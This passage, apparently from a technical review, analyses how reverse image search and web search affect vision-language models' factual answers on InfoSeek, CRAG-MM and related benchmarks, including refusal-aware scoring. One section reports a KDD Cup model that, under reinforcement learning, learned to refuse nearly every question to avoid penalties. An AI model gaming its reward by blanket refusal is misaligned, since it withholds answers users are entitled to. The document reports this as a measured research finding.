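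Some of these flips probably have nothing to do with search. The 315 changed outcomes make up 19% of the questions, which is within the range that Ye and colleagues found from harmless rewording on other datasets. Xu's team reported no second closed-book run, so we can't tell how many of the 94 harms would have happened without search. The 15 corrections and 15 harms for animals could mean that search had no effect, or that it corrected 15 answers and ruined 15 others.

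The other models broadly agree with GPT-4o about places and disagree about much of the rest:

| Net gain, points | Idefics2 | GPT-4V | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | +10.0 | +34.7 | +29.3 | +24.0 |
| Facilities | +4.0 | +28.7 | +22.0 | +24.0 |
| Locations | +4.7 | +22.7 | +17.3 | +16.0 |
| Plants | 0.0 | +12.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Other | +1.3 | +24.7 | +17.3 | +6.7 |
| Sport | −0.7 | +5.3 | +6.0 | +4.7 |
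| Vehicles | −0.7 | 0.0 | +4.7 | +3.3 |
| Organisations and companies | −2.7 | +11.3 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Objects | −6.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Animals | +2.0 | +4.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Food | +3.3 | +4.7 | −3.3 | −7.3 |

GPT-4V's large gains may come partly from attempting questions it would have refused without the named matches in the search results. Li and colleagues found that it often refused to answer when the image alone did not settle the question, but nobody counted here how often the matches led it to attempt an answer instead.

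### How firm is the food loss?

On food questions, 25 answers changed with search, 18 of them for the worse. If search made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be for better or worse, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be about 0.04 (exact sign test).

Taken alone, that result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But food is the worst of 11 categories, and with that many we should expect an uneven split somewhere. Multiplying the p-value by 11, the standard and rather strict correction, gives 0.48. By the same test, the gains on buildings, facilities and locations are clearly significant, with p below 0.00001 for each before correction. The gain on plants has a p-value of 0.017 before correction and 0.19 after. With 150 questions per category, GPT-4o's results show a gain for places but are inconclusive for every other category.

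In the table, the other models have net gains on the food questions under both scoring methods (the GPT-4 Turbo judge and the search for the reference string), so their results don't confirm a general loss on food.

| Model | Closed-book (judge) | With search page (judge) | Net gain (judge) | Net gain (reference string) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 32.0% | 35.3% | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| GPT-4V | 41.3% | 46.0% | +4.7 | +7.3 |
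| GPT-4 Turbo | 47.3% | 44.0% | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.7% | 47.3% | −7.3 | −2.0 |

GPT-4o loses 11 questions when graded by the judge and 3 when graded by the string rule. The judge is the better measure because its grades nearly always matched people's, but the loss is not a firm result, since it shrinks so much under another reasonable measure.

On the food questions, search raised the score of GPT-4V, the weakest of the three GPT-4 models without it, and lowered the score of GPT-4o, the strongest, the most. With search, all three scored between 44% and 47%. GPT-4o may have become good enough at food questions that a page of similar-looking dishes was worse than its own first answer, so the search results for food may not be unusually bad. The three models answered the same questions, however, so their results are not independent confirmations.

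### Naming the thing and recalling the fact

A closed-book model can fail to name the country of Bouzov Castle because its weights don't contain that fact, or because they do but the model doesn't recall it from the photograph. Xu and colleagues concluded that search helps mostly by naming the entity, after which the model recalls the fact from its weights. They had expected search to help mainly by supplying missing facts. They offer several pieces of evidence for their conclusion, some stronger than others.

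The most direct evidence is a manual check, which found that 99% of the search pages lacked the answer. The sample was only 99 questions, nine from each category, so the true share of pages with the answer could be as high as 5% or so. Even then, only about 90 of the 1,650 pages would contain an answer, while search produced 221 corrections, so most of the corrected answers must have come from somewhere other than the page.

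The oracle-name test replaces the photograph with the entity's name to check whether a model already has the relevant facts in its weights. A model without those facts shouldn't gain much from the name. All four models scored far higher with it, including Idefics2, which had hardly gained from search. The models therefore had facts that they did not use when given only the photographs.

The test also removes the image, and two later experiments separate recognition from recall more carefully. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) first asked each of five open models to name the subject of a picture and kept only the entities that model identified correctly. They then asked it factual questions about those entities, once with the picture and once with the name.

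Accuracy was 4 to 18 points lower with the picture than with the name. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap (43.3% with the picture, 47.6% with the name) and LLaVA-1.5-7B had the largest (27.6% and 45.3%). The set consists of popular entities, and nearly two-thirds are celebrities, so the gap could be different for buildings or obscure plants.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a much bigger gap in seven models, including GPT-4V. They used pictures of everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits. For each model, they kept a question only if the model could name the thing pictured, could answer when given both the picture and the name, and could not guess the answer from a meaningless image. On the remaining questions, models scored 84.7% with the name and 42.05% with the picture. Part of this gap comes from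 the filter, which keeps only questions the model has already answered correctly when given the name. The digits, which had the widest gap, also increase the average gap.

Both results cast doubt on the idea that search works simply as a recognition step, because a model can recognise the castle and still fail to connect it with the country. Li and colleagues had noticed the same problem in GPT-4V, which identified a well-known bridge but got its history wrong.

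One possible explanation, from Cohen and colleagues, is that the model identifies what is pictured too late to recall the fact. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B the identity of the thing pictured reached the rest of the prompt only at about layer 20, past the middle of the stack. That left few layers for finding the fact. When they asked for a person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to give the person's own name, as if the model had only recognized the person.

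A search page that spells out "Bouzov Castle" could therefore help even a model that had recognised the castle. A screenshot isn't quite equivalent to a typed name, though, because the model has to read the title from an image. Idefics2 seems to have had trouble doing this. When given the screenshot and asked only for the entity's name, Idefics2 answered correctly 27.8% of the time and GPT-4o 49.9%. The researchers report no naming score without the screenshot, so it is unknown how much search improved naming.

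To find out which part of the search results was useful, the researchers masked either the pictures or the text and reran GPT-4o on 550 questions spread evenly over the categories.

| Input to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No search page | 42.55% |
| Full search page | 48.00% |
| Search page with pictures hidden | 48.00% |
| Search page with text hidden | 45.82% |

Hiding the pictures did not reduce accuracy, as expected if the model only needed a name from the titles. But GPT-4o kept 60% of the gain when the titles were hidden. Similar pictures may help a model recognise a building by showing it from a clearer angle. Chance is another possible explanation, because the results with the full page and the page without text differ by only 12 questions. The test is therefore consistent with the model needing only a name, but is weak evidence for it.

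For the snake photographs, the model only has to name the snake, not recall any further fact about it. The researchers counted a species as correct only if the model gave its exact scientific name, and scored the genus separately.

| Model | Species, closed-book | Species, with search page | Genus, closed-book | Genus, with search page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
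| GPT-4V | 1.7% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 12.3% | 20.3% | 25.7% |

Search clearly helped the GPT-4 models name snakes, and their scores were again close. In a hand check of 50 photographs, the retrieved page contained the correct genus for 9 and the correct common name for another 8, or 34% in total. Where the page gave only the common name "Smooth Earth Snake", the model still had to supply *Virginia valeriae* from memory. The snake test is good evidence that reverse image search can identify things, but even with search GPT-4o got the species wrong in seven cases out of eight.

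If the screenshot helps only by naming what is in the image, it can't help with a fact that the model never learned. How much this matters depends on the questions. On Encyclopedic-VQA, the correct article improved PaLM's accuracy far more than the correct name did. InfoSeek questions are mostly about the kind of fact that Wikidata stores, such as a country or a designer, which a large model is more likely to have learned.

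The name also helps a system find the right article. Chen and colleagues' system identified the entity with CLIP, which was right 22.2% of the time, and then read Wikipedia articles. Replacing CLIP's guess with the correct entity raised accuracy from 19.3% to 52.0% on template questions and from 18.2% to 45.6% on human-written questions.

The kind of entity matters here too. *See the World, Discover Knowledge* (2025), a Chinese test without retrieval, scores recognition and the final factual question separately for eight topics. On modern architecture, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost as well on the factual questions as on recognition, so once it had identified a building it usually knew the fact too. Models were slightly weaker on nature topics, where the questions more often need specialist knowledge. That may be part of why a name helped so much more with buildings than with plants.

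### Does search help more with obscure entities?

Xu and colleagues also argue that search helps most with long-tail entities. They looked up how many Google results each entity had in GPT-4o's 221 corrections and 94 harms. The entities in the corrected questions had fewer results. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions and not only averages, gave p = 0.014.

The difference is probably real, but it doesn't establish the claim, partly because the two groups differ in their mix of categories. Food and animals, which have common names and enormous numbers of web pages, account for 33 of the 94 harms but only 22 of the 221 corrections. Buildings and facilities account for 12 harms and 84 corrections. The two groups would therefore have different result counts even if, among buildings alone, fame made no difference to whether search helped. A comparison within each category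 would have avoided this problem, but the samples would have been very small.

A subtler problem with comparing corrections to harms is that a correction can happen only where the closed-book model was wrong, and a harm only where it was right. Closed-book models tend to be right about famous things, so corrections will lean towards obscure entities and harms towards famous ones even if the search page is equally good for both. It would be more useful to group all 1,650 questions by result count and calculate the net gain in each group. Qiu and colleagues did this for SnapNTell, using page views instead of result counts, and found a larger gain for obscure entities, though with a different system.

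Google counts have a flaw of their own as well, because an obscure entity may share its name with something famous.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 11-category comparison on a newer model, although it would be cheap. A full run over InfoSeek and the snake data cost Xu's team about $20 to $110, depending on the OpenAI model.

Newer systems still use reverse image search. *SenseNova-MARS* (2025) describes an agent, a model that chooses and uses tools over several steps, whose reverse image search returns the titles and thumbnails of the top five matches, much the same material as the 2024 screenshot. *ToolSmith* (2026) gives its agent Google Lens to identify landmarks, plants, animals and other entities, then uses a second prompt to re-rank the matches by comparing them with the photograph. Both agents also have other tools, such as image cropping and text search, so their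 overall scores don't isolate the effect of reverse image search.

*Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) comes closer to repeating the 2024 study. It also used screenshots of Google image results, and it tested the method on InfoSeek, OK-VQA and Encyclopedic-VQA. In three set-ups the method scored 23.3%, 17.2% and 17.5% on InfoSeek, far below the GPT-4 models. The researchers' own system, which decides when to use the search results, improved on this, but in some set-ups it added little on OK-VQA and Encyclopedic-VQA. They think search did little harm there, which left little to fix. If they are right, the method does not always spoil one answer in seven, as it did with GPT-4o.

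The closest thing to a breakdown by kind of entity on a later model is LiveVQA, from *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Its questions are about images from news, videos and academic papers published between April 2024 and May 2025, mostly after GPT-4.1's training data ends. It has no categories for food, plants or animals. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on the simpler questions about news photographs, which ask the model to identify something in them. The last column is for MM-Search, a system that searches with images as well as words.

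| Question asks for | Closed-book | With text search | With MM-Search | Net gain from MM-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 38.8% | 36.4% | 42.9% | +4.1 |
| Person | 6.3% | 2.7% | 35.8% | +29.5 |
| Organisation | 50.7% | 48.5% | 55.9% | +5.2 |
| Event | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.1% | +17.9 |
| Object | 35.9% | 34.6% | 50.0% | +14.1 |
| All | 27.0% | 25.0% | 42.0% | +15.0 |

Text search lowered the score in every category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did even worse with it, falling from 28.0% to 17.6%. The naming account predicts this, because a text query can't find something that nobody has named yet. Searching with images raised the score in every category, and the gains were again largest where the model had started lowest.

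Search probably added less knowledge about people than the gain suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 46.4% of the people closed-book, so GPT-4.1's 6.3% seems to reflect reluctance to name people from photographs more than a lack of knowledge.

The test's design also enlarges the gain from search. Fu and colleagues kept only questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a web browser with reverse image search, and removed those that half of a small pool of models, including GPT-4.1, could answer unaided. Questions about locations gained least here and a great deal in the 2024 study, but the two results do not really conflict, because a news photograph taken at a location differs from a picture of a landmark.

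LiveVQA's harder questions require a further fact about the event, which the model is unlikely to have learned in training. Recognising the picture is therefore not enough, and the search system must also retrieve that fact. On the harder questions about news photographs, GPT-4.1 answered 5.1% correctly without search, 3.6% with text search and 27.2% with MM-Search.

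## Web search for smart-glasses photographs

Reverse image search helped GPT-4o most with buildings, in photographs that usually showed one large object in the middle. Smart glasses take worse pictures, in which the car someone is asking about may be small, half out of the frame, or parked between two others. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that Meta, which sells smart glasses, built for such pictures. It counts refusals, such as "I don't know", separately from wrong answers. Plain accuracy treats the two alike, so it can't show that retrieval sometimes makes a model refuse questions it used to answer correctly.

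### The photographs and the two indexes

CRAG-MM has 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations of two to six turns. People wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses took 79% of its 7,943 photographs, and the rest came from public sources. Meta asked for 15% of the first-person photographs to have a fault, such as poor light, blur, or a target partly outside the frame.

The single questions cover 13 domains, but more than half are about local places (937), plants and gardening (930), vehicles (860) or food (771). Only 462 ask for something the picture shows, such as the brand on a milk carton. Another 2,614 need one outside fact. The rest need several facts or some reasoning, as when someone looking at a dryer asks whether it would work in Europe.

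Systems in the main test search the same two indexes. The image index holds 68,000 pictures of 26,000 entities, with a short record of facts for each entity. It uses CLIP to match the photograph to these pictures. The index covers 93.4% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph finds the right one only 51.9% of the time. Cropping to the target by hand raises this to 58.0%, so clutter in the photograph explains only a small part of the misses. Meta deliberately made the matching hard by adding up to 30 similar-looking pictures of other entities for each original picture.

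The web index holds 800,000 pages and takes text queries. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first 50 results contain the needed fact for 88.6% of questions. A real system would probably do worse, because Meta collected the pages with queries from annotators who already knew what the photograph showed. Where the user had asked about "this book", an annotator could search for the author of *The Martian*, but a system has to identify the book from the photograph. In Meta's baseline, Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, writes the web query whichever model gives the final answer, so even GPT-5 mini depends on a weaker model to identify what the photograph shows.

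### Scoring refusals

The benchmark gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The truthfulness score is the average, which for single questions equals the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. GPT-5 mini, answering closed-book, got 37.4% right and 19.0% wrong and refused the other 43.7%, so its truthfulness score was 18.4.

An answer with probability *p* of being right adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 to the score on average, so answering helps only when *p* is above one half. A system that always refuses scores 0, and a model that is wrong more often than right can raise its expected score by refusing questions at random.

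GPT-4o grades the answers, and Wang and colleagues report that its grades matched human ones 99.1% of the time. Their precision and recall figures imply that around 86% of the answers in that check were refusals, which are trivial to grade, so the match rate is weaker evidence that GPT-4o grades attempted answers well. GPT-4o also rejected about 9% of the answers that people accepted, so the accuracies below are probably a little low.

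### Image search alone, then web pages

Meta tested each model without retrieval, then with up to 30 image-search results, then with web pages added. It prompted the models to answer "I don't know" when unsure.

| Model and input | Right | Refused | Wrong | Truthfulness | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, closed-book | 28.2% | 39.1% | 32.8% | −4.6 | 46% |
| with image search | 13.5% | 71.0% | 15.6% | −2.1 | 46% |
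| with image and web search | 30.1% | 50.1% | 19.8% | 10.3 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, closed-book | 36.6% | 38.0% | 25.4% | 11.2 | 59% |
| with image search | 37.9% | 36.8% | 25.3% | 12.6 | 60% |
| with image and web search | 49.9% | 22.6% | 27.5% | 22.4 | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini, closed-book | 37.4% | 43.7% | 19.0% | 18.4 | 66% |
| with image search | 39.3% | 43.9% | 16.8% | 22.5 | 70% |
| with image and web search | 48.7% | 34.1% | 17.2% | 31.5 | 74% |

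Image search gave Gemini and GPT-5 mini net gains of less than 2 points. Llama lost 14.7 points, more than half of its right answers, because it refused 71.0% of the questions with image search, up from 39.1% without it.

Llama was right in 46% of the answers it gave, both before and after image search, so the extra refusals removed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. Its truthfulness still rose by 2.5 points, because a model that is wrong more often than right gains from refusing more questions, even if it refuses at random. Truthfulness alone would therefore give the false impression that image search had helped.

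With image search alone, five of the nine models that Meta tested refused much more often, and six lost accuracy. Adding web pages then raised the rates of both right and wrong answers in all nine. Right answers rose by 16.6 points for Llama 90B and 9.4 for GPT-5 mini, while wrong answers rose by 4.2 and 0.4. Compared with answering without retrieval, image search and web pages together gave GPT-5 mini a net gain of 11.3 points, Gemini 13.3 and Llama 90B only 1.9.

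By contrast, with both kinds of search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals fell from 28.9% to 0.9% and its wrong answers rose from 40.2% to 68.4%, while its accuracy stayed at about 31%. Retrieval replaced refusals with wrong answers, a change that accuracy alone does not show.

### Why search results can lead to refusals

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found similar refusals in text-only models with about 7 billion parameters. They gave the models ten passages per question and varied how many were relevant. When all ten were irrelevant, the models refused more and answered less accurately, even on questions they reliably got right without passages. When one of the ten was relevant, the models' confidence again matched their accuracy well.

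Llama's results fit this pattern. A whole-photograph search misses the entity about half the time. The model then has records about other things and an instruction to use them only if it is confident they match the picture. With web pages added, Llama's refusal rate fell to 50.1%, still above its closed-book rate. In the conversations, with both kinds of search, its refusal rate rose from 25.0% to 46.1% and its accuracy fell from 42.2% to 37.1%.

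Wang and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and their test can't confirm it because they publish only totals, not which questions changed. Gemini and GPT-5 mini received the same image-search results and their refusal rates barely changed, so irrelevant results can't be the whole cause.

### Commercial systems

In September 2025 Meta also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on the questions, with each model using its own web search instead of the benchmark's indexes. The table compares them with Meta's baseline for Llama 3.2 11B and a winning system from the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest that used CRAG-MM that year.

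| System, single questions | Right | Refused | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | −2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, image and web search | 35.3% | 20.8% | 43.9% | −8.6 |
| KDD Cup winning team | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7 |

With the benchmark's indexes, GPT-5 was right far more often than GPT-5 mini, but their truthfulness scores were almost the same, at 32.2 and 31.5. GPT-5 attempted more of the questions, by 27 percentage points, and about half of the extra answers were right, a rate that leaves the truthfulness score unchanged. Meta didn't run the three commercial systems closed-book, so we can't tell from their scores how much searching added.

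The winning KDD Cup team's accuracy was 6.0 points lower than the baseline's, but its rate of wrong answers was 34.3 points lower. Of the answers it gave, 75% were correct, compared with 45% for the baseline, so unlike Llama 90B with image search, it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. The comparison is approximate because Meta scored the team on a private set of questions and the other systems on a public one.

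### How the KDD Cup teams cut wrong answers

Entrants had to use Llama models, and the leading teams mostly built on the 11-billion-parameter version. One contest allowed only image search, a second added web search, and a third used conversations.

In *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25*, the BlackPearl team (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the model answer the training questions with retrieved text, checked the answers with GPT-4o mini, and changed the target to "I don't know" wherever the answer was wrong. Training on these targets raised truthfulness in the conversation contest from 7.0% to 13.2%. Running several web queries per question and reranking the results together added only another 1.8 points. Using slightly fewer "I don't know" examples then raised the score to 17.6%, so the first version had been refusing too much.

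Reinforcement learning can push refusals much further. The Dianping-Trust-Safety team, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the model with the benchmark's own 1, 0 and −1. These are its results on single questions held out from training:

| Training and input | Right | Refused | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, untrained | 19.7% | 8.5% | 71.8% | −52.0 |
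| Fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's reasoning | 26.2% | 23.7% | 50.1% | −23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 5.9% | 90.9% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| Same, with questions in stages | 19.0% | 71.3% | 9.7% | 9.3 |
| Web search added | 28.2% | 58.7% | 13.1% | 15.1 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to refuse nearly every question because that was an easy way to avoid penalties. The team fixed this by increasing the share of hard questions during training. Training began with about 1,300 questions that GPT-4.1 could answer, moved to an even mix of easy and hard ones, and finished with two hard questions for every easy one.

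Web search then gave a net gain of 9.2 points, though it also increased wrong answers by 3.4 points. Much of the gain came from questions the model had previously declined, so a model that has learned to refuse can still benefit from retrieval. The team found image search results noisy even after cropping the images by hand, so they dropped image search and won the image-search contest with a model that used no retrieval.

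*Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes the CRUISE team's system, which came third in that contest by checking answers instead of retraining the model. The system answers once with retrieved text and once without, then asks the model whether the two answers agree. A further prompt has the model break the question into parts and rate confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. The system keeps an answer only if the two versions agree and the rating is at least 0.9, or 1.0 when it has no retrieved text.

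In the team's own test, plain retrieval raised right answers from 25.0% to 27.9% and wrong answers from 59.6% to 62.5%, so truthfulness did not change. The full system answered 14.4% of questions right and 2.9% wrong, and refused 82.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 104 questions, in which case the full system would have given three wrong answers.

The untrained 11B model's closed-book refusal rate also varied a great deal between tests: 34.4% in Meta's, 15.4% in CRUISE's and 8.5% in Dianping-Trust-Safety's. The questions differed somewhat, but much of the gap is probably due to differences in the prompts.

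Better queries also mattered. The db3 team (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) won the grand prize for first-person photographs. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* reports that adding the top one, three or five image-search results lowered accuracy. The team focused mainly on turning a question about "this car" into a web query that names the car. The scores below are approximate estimates of how many questions the system could answer correctly before any training in refusal.

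| Who writes the web query | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (original question) | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 46% |
| Llama trained on GPT-4o's queries | 44% |
| GPT-4o, with the correct answer supplied | 60% |

The last row roughly shows how well search would work if the system could always name the entity, because the correct answer usually mentions it. It probably overstates the benefit of a correct name, since the query can also contain the answer itself. Even so, the 14-point gap over ordinary GPT-4o suggests that a web index with 89% recall is of limited use when the system can't identify what to search for.

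Complicated pipelines did not always score well. *EURECOM participation @CRAG-MM 2025 challenge* (2025) describes an entry that segmented images and reranked web pages but scored −17.6% in the web-search contest, where refusing every question would have earned 0. By contrast, the team in fifth place on the automatic ranking for image search refused 94.0% of the questions, and got 4.4% right and 1.5% wrong.

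Human grading reduced this preference for refusing. Graders rechecked the leading entries, gave credit for right answers that the automatic judge had rejected, and gave half a point to useful answers with minor errors. Meta's final scores were much higher than the automatic ones. Team_NVIDIA rose from 7.5% to 23.3% in the web-search contest, moving from fourth place to first. BlackPearl dropped out of the top three there, and attributes its smaller gain to having had few answers marked wrong that graders could correct.

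Training a model to refuse doesn't always make it better at choosing which questions to answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained to refuse when the retrieved documents don't state the answer. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. On the questions they still attempted, both were about as accurate as before. The KDD Cup teams did better, possibly because they trained on questions from the same benchmark and labelled each by whether their own system could answer it. The models in *DeclineCraft* were trained to refuse based on the documents alone, but the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

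### Which photographs and questions were hardest

First-person photographs were harder than ordinary ones, with or without search. In *PixSearch* (Kim, Tao and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.2 11B without search got 21.0% right on first-person photographs and 34.2% on the others. With search it got 31.0% and 46.6%, similar net gains of 10.0 and 12.4 points. The paper calls this condition image search, but the overall scores nearly match Meta's for image and web search together, so the condition probably includes web pages.

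The paper's own 13-billion-parameter model can outline the target and search with only that region. On first-person photographs, it answered 32.6% of questions correctly when limited to searching by region and 26.7% when limited to searching with the whole image. On the other photographs, the scores were 44.5% by region and 44.8% with the whole image. Cropping helped only on the first-person photographs, where the target was likely to be small or surrounded by clutter.

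Poor image quality lowered truthfulness for all three commercial systems, by as much as 46%, though Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether that drop is relative or in points. The best score was 20% on dark photographs and 24% on partly hidden targets. The benchmark has only 300 dark photographs and 124 with a partly hidden target, and the public test set holds about 30% of the data, so these scores could easily shift with a different sample. The KDD Cup systems were steadier across the fault types. For Meta's baselines, adding image search changed truthfulness by −11% to +10%, depending on the fault.

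Truthfulness was up to 37% lower when a system had to recognise the target by its appearance, without a label or sign to read. It was also lower for less popular entities, consistent with the SnapNTell results.

Questions that need several facts were harder than most. In the KDD Cup, the prize-winning scores were 15.9% for simple questions, 10.3% for reasoning, 5.9% for questions that chain facts together, and 3.3% for comparisons and lists. These are probably not the best scores any team reached, because the db3 team scored 21.0% over all first-person photographs. Meta may have kept these prizes for teams that had not already won. The commercial systems also struggled with chained facts and comparisons, and with questions that need one specific outside fact.

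Wang and colleagues count the questions in each domain but give no accuracy by domain. The nearest evidence comes from the team db3, which found that GPT-4o extracted the correct entity name for about 40% of the questions and Llama 3.2 11B for about 20%. The team singles out vehicles, plants and food, three of the benchmark's four largest domains, as hard cases because different car models or related plants look so alike. One of its rules for combining its models was to refuse every question in a domain where none of them scored above zero.

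## Which step loses the answer

Meta's scores for CRAG-MM are totals, so when a system gets a question about "this car" wrong, the scores don't show whether it looked at the wrong car, misnamed the right one, or named it correctly but failed to find the fact. Oh and colleagues added labels to 1,149 of the benchmark's questions about first-person photographs so they could test these steps separately, and published the result in July 2026 as CRAG-MM-Diagnostics.

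Five annotators, starting from a program's suggestions, drew a box around each target, matched it to a Wikipedia article, and rewrote the question to name the entity. For example, "Is this sold in South America?" became "Is the Lexus GX 470 sold in South America?" If the original wording didn't single out one object, they also wrote a version that identified the object without naming it, such as "the grey car on the right". They dropped food, books, shopping and a few other domains because they couldn't link a question to one specific entity by sight, so the results don't cover them.

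### Finding the target

For the first step, the researchers asked each model for the coordinates of a box around the target. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. For example, a box of the right size that is too far left by a third of its width fails, because its overlap is exactly half of that area.

The best of the Qwen2.5-VL models drew a correct box for 67.8% of the questions. Llama 3.2 11B, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did far worse. Grounding DINO, a small detector (0.2 billion parameters) that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, did about as well as the Qwen models overall but worse than the large Qwen models when the wording was ambiguous.

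GPT-5's poor bounding boxes probably led to few wrong answers. It was among the best models at naming the target, which would be very unlikely if it had been picking out the wrong object. Qwen's developers trained it to write box coordinates, and that skill seems largely separate from identifying which car the question is about. The boxes matter mainly in systems that use them to crop the photograph.

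Ambiguous wording did more damage. When the researchers used the clearer questions, grounding accuracy on those photographs rose by an average of 44% (apparently a relative increase), although Llama and GPT-5 mini didn't improve. The person wearing the glasses knew which object they meant, but the photograph doesn't show where they were looking, so some of these failures are faults of the test. People also don't fully agree on which questions are ambiguous. On a sample of 100, the majority label from outside annotators matched the researchers' labels with a kappa of 0.605, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

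Averaged over the models, getting the box right correlated more strongly with the target's size (0.42) than with its distance from the centre (−0.25) or the number of objects in the scene (−0.12). The scoring rule may account for part of the size effect, since an error of 50 pixels ruins a small box and barely affects a large one.

### Naming the target

Next the researchers gave each model the whole photograph and the question, and asked only for the entity's name. GPT-5 got about 40% of the names wrong, and the open models did worse.

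Replacing the question with a generic one such as "What is this object?" lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, because the original wording narrows the possible answers. A question that mentions an SUV, for example, rules out most other vehicles. Cropping the photograph to the target slightly lowered accuracy for most models, though it helped when the question was ambiguous. The drop is presumably because the surroundings hold clues, such as a sign over a shop.

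Popularity was the clearest influence on naming accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.31 with the entity's Wikipedia page views. Visual prominence, a score that combines size, position and clutter, had a weak and unexpectedly negative correlation with accuracy (−0.17). Oh's team thinks this is because the prominent targets were more often obscure. That seems plausible, since people walk up to an unfamiliar plant to ask about it but may ask about a famous tower from far away.

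By contrast, popularity had almost no bearing on whether image retrievers, which match the photograph to labelled pictures, found the entity (0.05). An index can hold as many pictures of an obscure shrub as of a famous bridge, whereas a model learns most about what appears most often in its training data. This supports the usual argument for retrieval on long-tail entities, although the retrievers' overall recall was low.

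### The answers, rung by rung

For the last step, the researchers had GPT-4o mini judge the answers and counted refusals as wrong. They ran the full set of search conditions on two models, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

| What the model received | Qwen 32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and question (closed-book) | 26.2% | 48.9% |
| Text search added | 31.0% | 56.7% |
| Image search added | 27.2% | 61.5% |
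| Both searches | 34.4% | 61.5% |
| Both, after an automatic crop by Grounding DINO | 34.7% | 62.2% |
| Both, after a crop to the annotators' box | 36.1% | 62.2% |
| Entity's name in the question, no search | 34.7% | 59.6% |
| Entity's name in the question, text search | 57.2% | 73.3% |

The full automatic pipeline gave GPT-5 a net gain of 13.3 points, 12.6 of which came from image search alone. Text search added nothing to that, and cropping then added 0.7 points, or eight questions out of 1,149, which could easily be chance.

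Text search alone helped both models, even though the query was the user's original question, which often doesn't name the subject. Some questions do name one of the things to look up. Searching for "Which came out first, this model or the Ford Focus?" will find the Focus's launch date, and a language model that recognises the other car may already know when it came out.

Image search is harder to explain, because it gave GPT-5 12.6 points and Qwen only 1. CLIP, with the whole photograph as the query, placed the right entity among its first ten results for 32% of the questions. GPT-5 could name about 60% of the targets unaided, so the search isn't simply better at recognition. The list of candidates may instead work as a reminder. *Ground Then Rank* (2026) describes a "tip-of-the-tongue" effect in multimodal models, which identify an entity much better when they have candidate names to choose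 from. GPT-5 may be able to pick the right name out of ten, while Qwen may not, but Oh's team didn't test this.

The gain also depends on the set-up. In Meta's own test, image search gave GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, a net gain of only 1.9 points with a prompt that encouraged it to refuse when unsure.

### Is knowledge the main bottleneck?

Oh and colleagues conclude that most errors come from retrieving and reasoning over knowledge, and fewer from failing to find or name the target. Their main evidence is the closed-book score when the question includes the target's name. Without the name, GPT-5 got 51.1% of the questions wrong. Adding it raised the score by 10.7 points, which recovered 20.9% of the errors. For Qwen, adding the name recovered 11.5% of the errors.

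That comparison tests the name where it is least likely to help, because the model can't look the name up. The name helped much more with text search turned on.

| | Without the name | With the name | Gain from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no search | 48.9% | 59.6% | +10.7 points |
| GPT-5, text search | 56.7% | 73.3% | +16.6 points |
| Qwen 32B, no search | 26.2% | 34.7% | +8.5 points |
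| Qwen 32B, text search | 31.0% | 57.2% | +26.2 points |

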